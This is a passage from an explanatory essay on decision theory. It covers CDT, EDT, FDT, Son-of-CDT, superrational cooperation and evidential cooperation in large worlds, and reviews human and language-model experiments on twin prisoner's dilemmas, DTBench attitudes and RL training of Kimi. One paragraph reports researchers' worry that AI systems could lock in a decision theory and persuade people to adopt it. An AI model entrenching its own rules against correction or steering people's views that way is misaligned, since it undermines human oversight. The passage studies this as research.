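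After drinking the soda, an EDT agent expects $900,000 if it chooses chocolate and $101,000 if it chooses vanilla, so it chooses chocolate. Before drinking, committing to a flavour would give it no evidence about the soda, so it would expect $500,000 from committing to chocolate and $501,000 from committing to vanilla. It would therefore bind itself to vanilla if it could, even though it would choose chocolate a few minutes later without the commitment.

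### The rule a causal agent would adopt

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows that a CDT agent would not rewrite itself into something like an FDT agent. In the paper's example, a CDT agent has a chance to rewrite itself, and then someone copies it. Each copy gets another chance to rewrite itself, and then the two play a prisoner's dilemma.

The agent should rewrite itself to cooperate before it is copied. Both copies will then inherit the new rule, so with the payoffs used here it will get 1 instead of 0. If it doesn't rewrite itself in time, neither copy will do so later, because by then neither can affect what the other does. The agent wants the same things before and after the copying, but it can affect less afterward.

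A CDT agent that foresees this will want to prevent the change. It will adopt a rule, called Son-of-CDT, that makes each later choice the one that would have looked best at the moment of rewriting, given what the agent could affect then. Suppose an agent adopts the rule at 7 a.m. and later faces Newcomb's problem. It takes one box if the predictor examined it at 8 a.m., but both boxes if the predictor examined it at 6 a.m., even if the predictor foresaw the rewrite. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, adds that any further agents it builds will keep the 7 a.m. cut-off. Son-of-CDT is stable because an agent that follows it still doesn't count correlations from before the cut-off as a reason to act, and so has no reason to move the cut-off earlier.

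Soares and Fallenstein show how costly this can be in a case they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher who predicts programs perfectly has a CDT agent's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher gets the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it can never pay.

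An agent that was sure to take this chance would never face the virus. But the CDT agent reasons that it can't now affect the researcher's forecast, which is based on its original code. If the virus is coming anyway, being able to pay will save $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent might even spend $49 million to avoid the change. The Binding Principle can't excuse this result, because the agent could bind itself and declines to.

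The same reasoning applies to distant twins. Imagine two identical CDT agents, too far apart to exchange signals, who both adopt Son-of-CDT at 7 a.m. They now run the same code, and neither wants to change it. But whatever made them alike happened before 7 a.m., and neither agent's rewrite affected the other. If they play a prisoner's dilemma, each defects and gets 0.

Step 3 is therefore false, because a reflectively consistent rule can require an agent to defect against an exact copy of itself. An agent that follows son-of-CDT cooperates with copies made after the rewrite and with predictors who examine it after the rewrite, but the rule gives it no reason to do anything for those who never examine it.

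A causal agent in Retro Blackmail has a causal reason to accept the change if it thinks it might be the researcher's simulation and cares what happens to the real agent. Neal makes a similar argument about Newcomb's problem. This reasoning doesn't help distant twins if neither simulates the other.

### Where reflection leads from different starting points

Agents use their present rule to evaluate the alternatives, so the rule they end up with depends on the one they started with. This undermines a possible defense of Step 4, that agents would reach a more cooperative rule whatever their starting rule.

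Suppose an EDT agent is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a distant twin and can rewrite itself first. Rewriting itself to cooperate would be evidence that its twin is doing the same, which would give it a payoff of 1 instead of 0, so it adopts a rule that makes it cooperate. An FDT agent would cooperate without rewriting itself, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT is "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems". They base this on worked examples, not a proof, and they accept that no rule does best in every setting. For example, an FDT agent would have a reason to change if a predictor rewarded only EDT agents.

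Even two agents who start with CDT can end up acting differently. If one adopts Son-of-CDT at 7 a.m. and the other at 9 a.m., and a predictor examines both at 8 a.m., the first will take one box and the second will take both. Neither will see any reason to adopt the other's rule.

A funding proposal on the grants site Manifund, for research by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen, warns that agents can get stuck with a decision theory. Because CDT, or its successor theory, is self-consistent, an agent that leans toward it may never abandon it, and greater intelligence won't necessarily help. An agent that can influence its successors' decision theory will try to pass on its own, and the proposal notes that this is true of other theories too. The researchers worry that AI systems might become attached to a theory before anyone has thought carefully about it, and might then persuade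 people to accept it. The proposal doesn't prove that agents can get stuck, but Soares and Fallenstein's analysis supports the claim in the case of CDT.

Agents who can change their minds in other ways need not get stuck. Spohn, for example, was a two-boxer for decades before philosophical argument, rather than a calculation of what changing his rule would cause, led him to one-boxing. But people who reason this way do not all reach the same conclusion either. Schwarz describes how the idea of binding oneself to one-box can grow into the idea of always choosing as successful agents would. He lists three theories that philosophers and others have built on this idea: Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, Meacham's cohesive expected utility theory and FDT.

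Agents might also converge through experience, as the philosopher Preston Greene predicts in a dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013). Greene expects people to notice when their rules leave them worse off than they need to be and, given enough time and enough variety in their circumstances, to move toward rules that reliably bring success. This is plausible for dealings with neighbours and predictors. But whether an agent cooperates or defects with strangers it can't observe, it never learns what they did, so experience can't teach it which rule works better with them.

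### The same rule with different inputs

Even if all reflective agents arrived at the same decision rule, they might not act alike, because what the rule recommends depends on each agent's beliefs and values.

Two FDT agents play the prisoner's dilemma, and each thinks the other is either an exact copy of itself or unrelated to it. Under FDT, an agent cooperates if it gives more than a one-half probability to the other being a copy. If one agent puts this probability at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, the first cooperates and gets −1, while the second defects and gets 2.

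Agents with the same beliefs can still choose differently if their values differ. In the earlier example of compromise in a large universe, if 90% of agents were type A, full compromise harmed the A-agents' values and benefited the B-agents' values. All the agents can agree on this and follow the same rule, but only the B-agents have reason to want full compromise.

For updateless agents, such differences may never disappear. In the counterfactual mugging, the best policy depended on the probability an agent initially gave to there being a second predictor who rewards people for refusing. An agent that started with a probability of 0.2 will pay Omega, and one that started with 0.5 will refuse, even if both later see the same evidence.

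Exact copies in the same situation will choose alike because they are copies, whether or not they have reflected on their decision rule. An agent can't expect the same choice from a merely similar mind just because both have reflected. It also needs some idea of the other's rule, beliefs and values, and of whether the remaining differences would change the choice.

### Whether a stable rule is a correct one

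Reflective consistency alone doesn't show that a decision rule is right, because clearly bad rules can have it too. Yudkowsky jokes that someone who always picks the first option in alphabetical order would keep doing so after reflection, because no decision theory's name comes before "alphabetical".

Arbital's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors that think as it does in that respect. This is stricter than reflective consistency. An agent that accepts any plan above a certain expected utility is consistent, because it will approve of a successor like itself, but it isn't stable, because it may also approve of one that always looks for the best plan. A goal can be stable without being good. For example, an agent that wants only to make paperclips will build only successors with the same goal, since any others would make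 fewer paperclips.

A rule can also fail the test and still be correct. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a robber who threatens to shoot your children unless you open a safe. You take a drug that makes you very irrational for a while, so threats no longer influence you and the robber gains nothing by making them. Parfit called this rational irrationality, because it is rational to take the drug even though what you then do is irrational. A causal theorist can likewise say that it is rational to become a one-boxer but that one-boxing itself is irrational.

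David Gauthier rejected this separation between a disposition and the acts that follow from it. His "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people it expects to cooperate in return, even when defecting would pay more. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) quotes Gauthier's test, under which a disposition is rational if and only if an agent who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. Gauthier held that acting on a rational disposition is also rational.

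The constrained maximizer's success depends on whether people can recognize one another's dispositions. Suppose half of a population are constrained maximizers, the rest always defect, and people meet in random pairs. If everyone can recognize the others' dispositions, constrained maximizers get 1 from each other and 0 from defectors, averaging 0.5, while defectors get 0. If nobody can and the constrained maximizers cooperate with everyone, they average 0 and the defectors average 1. Greene's dissertation argues that cases of this kind all depend on others being able to predict the agent reliably. Gauthier's test therefore supports cooperation among people who can recognize each other's dispositions much more than cooperation among strangers who can't.

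Greene thinks decision theorists should test decision theories much as a pharmacologist tests drugs, by working out how people who use each theory would fare. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing does better in a thought experiment that compares acts, because taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever it contains. If the experiment compares decision theories instead, a theory that recommends one-boxing does better, because adopting it affects the prediction. Greene thinks the disagreement about Newcomb's problem is mostly about whether to test acts or theories.

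This approach has a precedent in Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. If two people win a prize by naming the same side of a coin, game theory gives them no reason to prefer either side, and choosing at random would succeed half the time. But a large majority of people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is rational, whatever its justification.

Greene's standard also favours taking one box when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. A review of *Newcomb's Problem*, the book in which Greene's essay appeared, points out that such an agent knowingly chooses the worst option available. Greene can reply that people who would do this are the ones who find the million there. Someone who thinks rationality is about acts will still ask why that matters once the money is visible. Success alone doesn't settle the dispute, because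 the two sides disagree about whose success to measure and from what point.

### A ranking by average payoff

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) makes the standard of success precise. He asks which decision theory a policy-maker should want everyone to follow if she could choose it for them, for instance through education. He scores a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility in the population if everyone followed d.

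Sjölander compares three theories. An agent is represented by ε, which stands for all the background factors that make one person differ from another.

| Theory | What the agent tries to maximize | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Average utility among people who do act a | E(U given A = a) |
| CDT | Average utility if everyone did act a | E(U(a)) |
| Personal decision theory (PDT) | Her own utility if she did act a | E(U(a, ε) given ε) |

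PDT is Sjölander's own proposal. He suspects that some writers already meant something like it by "CDT", since an agent would normally care about what an act does for her, not for the average person.

The ranking assumes that agents have correct beliefs about whatever quantity they maximize under their theory, and that a decision theory affects an agent's utility only through the act she chooses. Under the first assumption, EDT agents all choose the same act as each other, and so do CDT agents, because they all use the same population averages. CDT agents choose the act with the highest average utility when everyone does it, so no theory that leads everyone to a single act can do better. CDT therefore does at least as well as EDT. PDT does at least as well as any theory, because each agent chooses what is best for her.

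In the smoking lesion problem, for example, suppose 60% of people get a utility of 1 if they smoke and 0 if they don't, and the other 40% get the reverse. CDT agents all smoke, for an average of 0.6. If the lesion makes smoking look bad enough in the statistics, EDT agents all abstain and average 0.4. PDT agents each choose the act that gives them a utility of 1, so their average is 1. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the first assumption gives PDT agents exact knowledge of what each act would bring them personally, while EDT and CDT agents need to know only averages.

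In Newcomb's problem the second assumption fails, because the predictor may respond to the agent's decision theory as well as to facts such as her age or education. CDT and PDT agents take both boxes, and EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a two-boxing forecast would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. CDT scores higher only if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual amounts. CDT therefore scores higher if the predictor looks only at things that a change of theory wouldn't affect, since Δ is then zero, but EDT scores higher if Δ is even 0.002.

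Sjölander's model covers agents who act independently, and he leaves their interactions to future work. A policy-maker who could set the rule for a whole population of twins would want one that makes them cooperate, because each would then get 1 instead of 0. But a single twin sets only her own rule. Causal theorists and their critics disagree about whether she should choose as if she were also setting the other twin's, and a score calculated by changing everyone's rule at once can't settle that disagreement.

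## Whether similar reasoners do choose alike

Careful reflection doesn't by itself lead agents to the same decision rule, so whether similar agents choose alike is partly an empirical question. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether similar agents make the same choice, whether they expect to, and whether they treat that expectation as a reason to choose one way rather than another. Two causal decision theorists who play a prisoner's dilemma against each other will both defect, and each may correctly predict that the other will, but neither treats this as a reason to cooperate. Superrational cooperation works only if the answer to all three questions is yes.

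### Experiments on people

In 1983, Hofstadter asked twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma in which each made a single choice that would count against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Hofstadter hoped his friends would see that they were all in the same position and would therefore all cooperate. Six cooperated and fourteen defected.

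Each defector won 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43, and each cooperator won 5 × $3 = $15. Everyone would have won $57 if all twenty had cooperated, and $19 if all had defected. Of the 190 pairs of friends, 106 (56%) made the same choice. With these payoffs, an EDT agent would cooperate only if it thought the chance of a match was above 71%. Most of the matches were between defectors, and each cooperator matched only 5 of the 19 others.

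Some of the cooperators had different reasons from Hofstadter's. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the person who sold it. This preference about what sort of person to be would give him the same reason to cooperate with people who were nothing like him.

Shafir and Tversky, who ran the Newcomb experiment described earlier, also studied the prisoner's dilemma in 1992. Eighty Princeton students played a series of games, each supposedly against a different person. In some rounds they learned the other player's move before choosing their own.

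| What the participant knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's move | 37% |

The other player must have either cooperated or defected, so people who would defect in both cases should also defect when they don't know which one happened. If participants had reasoned this way, the cooperation rate among those who didn't know the other player's choice would have been between 3% and 16%.

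An EDT agent could produce this pattern. Its choice can be evidence about the other player's move while that move is unknown, but not once the agent has learned it. Shafir and Tversky doubted that participants believed their choices could influence the other player. They suggested that people sometimes act as if they had such an influence without believing they do, and called this "quasi-magical" thinking. People may instead think about what would be best for both players while the outcome is open, and about their own payoff once they know the other's move. The percentages alone can't distinguish these explanations. Most participants defected even when they didn't know the other's move.

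### How often copies of a model agree

AI models allow a stricter test, because researchers can run the same model many times on the same instructions. But language models usually choose each word partly at random, so even exact copies may give different answers. If two copies each independently cooperate with probability c, they make the same choice with probability c² + (1 − c)². This is 82% when c is 0.9, but only 50% when c is 0.5.

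Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often language models agree with each other, and people with each other, when there is no right answer. They asked 16 models and 301 people 12 questions, such as to name a city, a colour or a positive number. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward either for matching another participant of their own kind or for giving a different answer. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

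| | Copies of one model | Pairs of different models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Reward for matching | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Reward for differing | 27% | 8% | 4% |

Copies of a model therefore agree far more often than people do, even when they have no reason to. They also change their answers when matching is rewarded. When asked for a positive number, models answered "1" about 6% of the time when matching didn't matter and 79% of the time when it did.

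The models already chose alike in the main experiment, where the instructions described the other participant only as another language model. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that they faced an identical copy, agreement rose by about 2 percentage points where matching was rewarded and fell by about 2 points where differing was rewarded. The models mentioned the copy more often in their written reasoning, but their answers hardly changed.

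More thought can also make copies less alike. When the instructions asked models to think thoroughly before answering a question with no reward for matching, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%. Hofstadter's argument depends on careful reasoners converging. However, his analogy was with arithmetic, where they can converge on the one correct answer, while a question that asks for the name of a city has no correct answer.

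Both participants in these games want the same thing, whereas a prisoner's dilemma also gives each player a reason to defect. In that case models tend to both defect, which is worse for both than cooperating. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering.

### Telling models how similar they are

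*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about similarity changes this. The researchers gave nine language models a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, each increased by 1. The instructions told each model to maximize its own points and stated that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage "similar to yours", from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The researchers collected ten answers at each step.

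With no mention of similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The ninth, the older GPT-4o, chose more or less at random throughout. The others responded to the stated similarity in three ways:

- Six models defected at 0% and cooperated fully at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B.
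- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, including 100%.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, and then less and less until it always defected at 100%.

The models' written reasoning helps to explain the differences. At 100% similarity, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both argued that defecting was better whatever the other player did, and that the other player would reason the same way and also defect. Like a causal decision theorist, they used the similarity to predict that the other player would defect, not as a reason to cooperate.

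Models that cooperated usually did so for selfish reasons. Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the arguments in the written reasoning. Maximizing one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model at every level of stated similarity, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the stated similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning.

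The same model could also reach opposite conclusions from the same prompt. At 60% similarity, Gemma cooperated in one run because cooperating made the other player more likely to cooperate, and defected in another because defection was the dominant option. At 50%, Kimi calculated that the two options had equal expected payoffs, then cooperated in one run and defected in another. So even a perfect copy of such a model may follow a different decision theory in a given run.

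The wording matters too. When the researchers stated how different the players were instead of how similar, Claude defected at every level, and Gemma cooperated only when told the difference was 0%. Gemini and GPT behaved much as before. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but wasn't available.

These were mostly cheaper models, not their developers' strongest. But the results fit those of *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, in which Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. They found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. Cooperation depended on the correlation the model inferred, not on whether the other player was the same model.

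### An equilibrium for similar players

Kundu and colleagues define a "similarity equilibrium" to describe this behaviour. Suppose all players in a symmetric game follow the same strategy, and one of them considers switching to another. In a Nash equilibrium, she assumes that the others would keep their strategy. Here she assumes that each of the others would make the same switch with probability s, and otherwise keep their strategy. The shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no player expects to gain by switching.

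With the payoffs used here, the calculation for the prisoner's dilemma is short.

1. If both players defect, each gets 0. A player who switches to cooperating expects s × 1 + (1 − s) × (−1) = 2s − 1, which is a gain if s is above one half.
2. If both cooperate, each gets 1. A player who switches to defecting expects s × 0 + (1 − s) × 2 = 2 − 2s, which is a gain if s is below one half.

The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection when s is below one half and mutual cooperation when s is above it. At s = 0 the concept is the same as Nash equilibrium. At s = 1 the players must follow whichever shared strategy is best for them all, as Hofstadter thought they should.

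This threshold is consistent with the evidential threshold of 0.75. A player who doesn't switch with you may still make the same choice as you, so s isn't the probability of a match. At s = 0.5, that probability is 0.75, averaged over your two options.

The models didn't all interpret the stated percentage the same way, which may be why they switched at different points. Qwen assumed that a 40% similar agent would copy its choice with probability 0.4 and otherwise defect, which gives a threshold of 50%. In one run at 80%, Claude calculated payoffs of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. This assumes that an agent that doesn't match does the opposite, which gives a threshold of 75%.

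The theory predicts some changes in behaviour well. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and the models' choices didn't change noticeably. Making the other player's cooperation more valuable lowers the threshold, to 20% in one version and about 10% in another. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost always once the stated similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. Gemini switched to cooperating more sharply when it had more time to reason.

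The predicted threshold fits models' choices less well with three players. In a public goods game, each player could keep one unit or contribute it to a pool, which was then increased by half and divided equally. Contributing leaves a player 0.5 worse off and each of the others 0.5 better off. A player who starts contributing expects an average of 2s others to join her, so she gains if s is above one half, as before. But Claude never contributed, DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42% of the time, and only Gemini contributed reliably from 60% similarity. Models may be discouraged by the low probability that both of the others will join, which is 25% at s = 0.5, although a contributor breaks even if just one does.

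Some games have no similarity equilibrium for values of s between 0 and 1. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept mainly to describe how models behave, and they accept that it won't persuade a causal theorist. On the causal view, the other player's move stays the same when you switch, so s should be 0 in the calculation even if you both always choose alike.

### Similarity that means nothing

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it reflects how the other player makes this kind of choice. To test whether models account for this, Kundu and colleagues told them where the score supposedly came from. The sources included questions about Newcomb-like problems, personality tests and, as controls, sequences of coin tosses and die rolls.

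The source of the scores made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to high scores even when the scores came from coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated these scores as meaningless, and at a score of 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. People can make similar mistakes. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to a stranger who shared their birthday.

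Models were also poor judges of similarity. In another experiment, each model read a second model's answers to a set of test questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and rated how similar the two models were. The models gave high ratings even for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which their answers often disagreed. When the researchers told pairs of models how often their answers to this test had agreed, the models nearly always defected, and their average payoff was 0.02 on the scale used here. When the researchers used the models' own ratings instead, the average was 0.62.

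The inflated ratings made the models better off because models' belief that they are similar can help make it true. If two models both cooperate whenever they see a high score, they will choose alike when they see one, even if the score is random. They only need to respond to the score in the same way. A model that doesn't respond this way, such as GPT 5.4 mini, would get 2 from each model that cooperated with it, and that model would get −1.

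A model could instead judge similarity from what its partner does. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) follows up Meulemans and colleagues' work on embedded agents. It reports that AI agents that plan ahead settle consistently into cooperation in simple social dilemmas. The researchers explain this by the same evidential reasoning as before, with each agent inferring from its partner's behaviour how similar the two are. This is a better basis for cooperation than an unexplained percentage, but the agents need a history of interaction to infer similarity.

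### When copies have to do different things

Thinking alike can also be a disadvantage, as in the Platonia dilemma, where exactly one person has to send a telegram. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of language models also had this difficulty, giving the same answer 27% of the time when rewarded only for differing.

The models had many other answers available. When copies were asked to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, they agreed only 12% of the time. In the original task, the models usually reasoned that an obscure answer would be best, but copies often settled on the same one.

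In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this contrast in a wider range of games. They tested thirteen models in one-shot games without communication, and told each model only that the other players were running the same model. They scored the players' combined payoff on a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and −1 is the worst possible outcome.

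Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games. Gemini achieved the best outcome in five of the seven types of game. The other eleven models were smaller ones that anyone can download. Some of them did well in games where players gain by making the same choice, and most scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, a prisoner's dilemma score would equal the share of cooperative choices.

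In games where the players had to choose different actions, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible outcome. Two copies with the same information have no basis for deciding which of them should take which action, so they tend to choose the same one unless they randomize. The commercial models mostly avoided this problem. Larger models among the eleven did not reliably do better than smaller ones.

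Larger groups were also harder. Sinishaw and colleagues had the smaller models play in two teams of two or three. The best models still scored above 0 in several games with two actions, but nearly all scores were below 0 with three actions. The researchers left out the commercial models at this stage because of the cost.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the models knowing they faced copies, because Sinishaw and colleagues didn't report how models played the same games without being told. A model could score above 0 in a matching game because one option stands out, as "heads" does for people. The other experiments suggest that knowing they face copies matters more in the prisoner's dilemma, where models usually defect if they're told nothing about similarity, than in pure matching games.

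### What models answer when asked about decision theory

Researchers can also ask models directly which decision theory they favour. The main test for this is DTBench, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. It has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Oesterheld wrote most of them, and Anthropic reports that Emery Cooper, another specialist, independently checked all the questions that measure capability.

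The 407 capability questions, such as what a given theory recommends in a particular case, have correct answers. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether one should take one box, and have no agreed answers. Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI.

More capable models tend to reject CDT. On the benchmark, models with higher capability scores more often gave answers on attitudes that went against CDT. The correlation was about 0.8 across all the models tested, 0.97 among Anthropic's models, and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

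Better reasoning may lead models to reject CDT, which would suggest that able reasoners tend to converge. But for Anthropic's main models, the correlation with release date was also 0.97, so anything that changed steadily from one generation to the next, such as the amount of training text from LessWrong, would explain the result equally well. Models are also trained on one another's outputs, so agreement between different companies' models isn't independent evidence. The developers found that a model's general capability predicted its attitudes even after allowing for how well it understood the particular case, but they don't know why.

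The stated attitudes are also easy to shift. In one informal test, a Claude Fable model took both boxes when asked in the usual way, but one box when told to disregard what most philosophers think, so its first answer may have been partly a report of expert opinion. Most DTBench questions also do not distinguish EDT from FDT, so two models with identical scores could disagree about cases such as the smoking lesion.

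### Training a model against its own copies

Training can move a model in the other direction. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which researchers trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of the game, each played against another run of itself. In one version, two vendors at a fair must each hold their price or slash it, and the other vendor is "another instance of this model with the same weights". Most versions used a story like this, and none used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin".

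The researchers trained Kimi with reinforcement learning. Kimi made 16 attempts at each prompt, and the researchers scored each attempt by its average payoff against the other 15. Training then made Kimi more likely to repeat attempts that scored above the group's average and less likely to repeat those that scored below it.

Suppose 8 of the 16 attempts cooperate. With the payoffs used here, the scores are:

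- A cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so it scores (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15, or about −0.07.
- A defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, so it scores (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15, or about 1.07.
- The group's average is 0.5.

The training therefore makes defection more likely. The same happens with any other mixture of choices.

| Cooperators out of 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
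|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

A defector always scores about 1.13 more than a cooperator in the same group, so each round of training favours defection, even as the average payoff falls toward 0. If all 16 attempts in a group make the same choice, they get the same score and the training has no effect. The method never rewards a group for cooperating more than another group. It compares each attempt with the others while holding their choices fixed, as a causal theorist does in the dominance argument.

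The researchers trained Kimi for 70 steps and then asked it which decision theory was correct. Over 1,000 samples, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, while 2 changed the other way. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so the shift wasn't simply a loss of capability.

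The effect depended on how the researchers worded the question. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. When they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it always answered no, both before and after training.

In a sample from the start of training, Kimi's reasoning about the two stalls was that the other vendor would match its choice, so it held its price. In a sample from the end, it still expected the other vendor to reason the same way, but concluded that both would slash their prices. Training seems to have left Kimi still expecting a match but no longer treating it as a reason to cooperate.

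Even an EDT agent might defect against a copy that chooses partly at random. If Kimi knew that it cooperated in exactly 90% of runs, its choice in one run would be no evidence about its choice in the other. The choice is evidence only to the extent that Kimi is unsure how often it cooperates. Even if Kimi thought every rate of cooperation equally likely, the evidence would be too weak with these payoffs, as it was in the earlier case of two strangers from the same population. An EDT agent would cooperate if it were confident that its rate was close to either 0% or 100% but didn't know which.

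The researchers describe this as a demonstration that the effect is possible, in a very simple setting designed to make it easy to observe. Companies are unlikely to train models on twin dilemmas directly, and the effect may be much weaker in ordinary training with several agents. A different scoring rule could also reverse it. If each attempt received the pair's combined payoff, that payoff would be 2 when both cooperated, 1 when only one did and 0 when neither did, so training would favour cooperation. The way developers calculate rewards can therefore affect whether copies of a model cooperate, even if nobody was thinking about decision theory.

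### Agents with no common origin

The agents in these experiments have much in common. The people belong to one species and mostly one culture. The AI models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which include Hofstadter's columns and decades of argument about Newcomb's problem. Kimi often used the word "superrationality" in its reasoning before training. When two models cooperate with their copies for the same stated reason, they may have learned that reason from the same texts rather than worked it out independently.

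Agreement also falls as agents have less in common. With no reward for matching, copies of one model agreed 58% of the time and different models agreed 36% of the time, though different models still learn from much of the same text. Nobody has agents that share neither code nor training, so their rate of agreement can't be tested. It might fall to chance, or level off above chance if some choices follow from reasoning that any capable agent would do.

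The experiments on stated similarity can't settle this either, because the experimenter supplies the correlation. Models cooperate with a correlated stranger as readily as with a copy, but this only shows what they do once they believe in a correlation. It isn't evidence that strangers' choices are in fact correlated with theirs.

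## Whether the correlation reaches agents nobody can observe

Even if correlation is a reason to act, and similar agents on Earth often choose alike, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) needs more, because it concerns agents nobody will ever meet or measure. The earlier example, in which an A-agent gained by compromising, relied on two questionable assumptions: that her choice made distant agents slightly more likely to compromise, and that this shift was equally large for A-agents and B-agents.

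In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) collect and reply to the objections that come up most often in conversations about ECL. They both favour the idea but concede a good deal on several points.

### An estimate that nobody can check

Suppose an A-agent thinks her compromise makes each B-agent 0.1 percentage points more likely to compromise. She can't check this estimate the way a weather forecaster can check a year of 70% rain forecasts, by counting the wet days, because she can't observe the B-agents. A deeper difficulty would remain even if she could see everything they did.

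Two programs, Alice and Bob, play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each can read the other's code, but the code is too complex for either to work out what the other will do. Alice notices that the two programs have a similar structure, so she thinks they will probably make the same move. On one view, the correlation between their moves exists only in her beliefs. Each program has only one possible output, so the code contains no fact about what Bob would have done if Alice's output had been different. If so, such correlations are subjective, and two agents can disagree about them without either being wrong about the code.

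Such a disagreement can prevent cooperation. With the payoffs used earlier, an EDT agent cooperates if doing so raises the other player's probability of cooperating by more than 0.5. Suppose Alice thinks her cooperation would raise it from 0.2 to 0.9, and Bob thinks his would raise it only from 0.4 to 0.7. Alice cooperates and gets −1, while Bob defects and gets 2.

Experience may not correct Bob's estimate of what others would have done if he had cooperated. Each time he defects, he can learn only what they do when he defects. His estimate is like a bet that is settled only if some event happens, and the event never happens. He could become excellent at predicting what programs actually do and still have a poor estimate, or one that nobody else shares.

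One reply is that capable agents will probably use similar methods. Predictions about what programs do can be right or wrong, so if only a few methods predict well, most capable agents will find them and may then judge correlations in the same way. This is plausible for easy cases, since any competent agent expects an exact copy to match it. It is less certain for agents who are only somewhat alike, because two methods can make the same predictions about what happens but give different answers about what would have happened otherwise. Agents who meet could also discuss their estimates or occasionally cooperate as an experiment, but distant agents can't.

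Nguyen and Aldred don't answer this objection directly, but they accept that functional decision theory has no clear formal version, so nobody knows how far the logical connection between exact copies extends to near-copies. An evidentialist can say that she always acts on her own probabilities, even for one-off events with no track record. That is a fair defence of acting on an estimate, but two careful evidentialists can still reach opposite conclusions about ECL, and no possible observation could settle the matter. If distant agents estimate the correlation differently from her, they are also less likely to choose as she does.

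### Closer ties to agents who share one's values

The A-agent's calculation assumed that her choice was equally good evidence about both types. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He considers this a key reason to doubt that ECL should guide the actions of humans and early AI systems, and probably of advanced superintelligences too.

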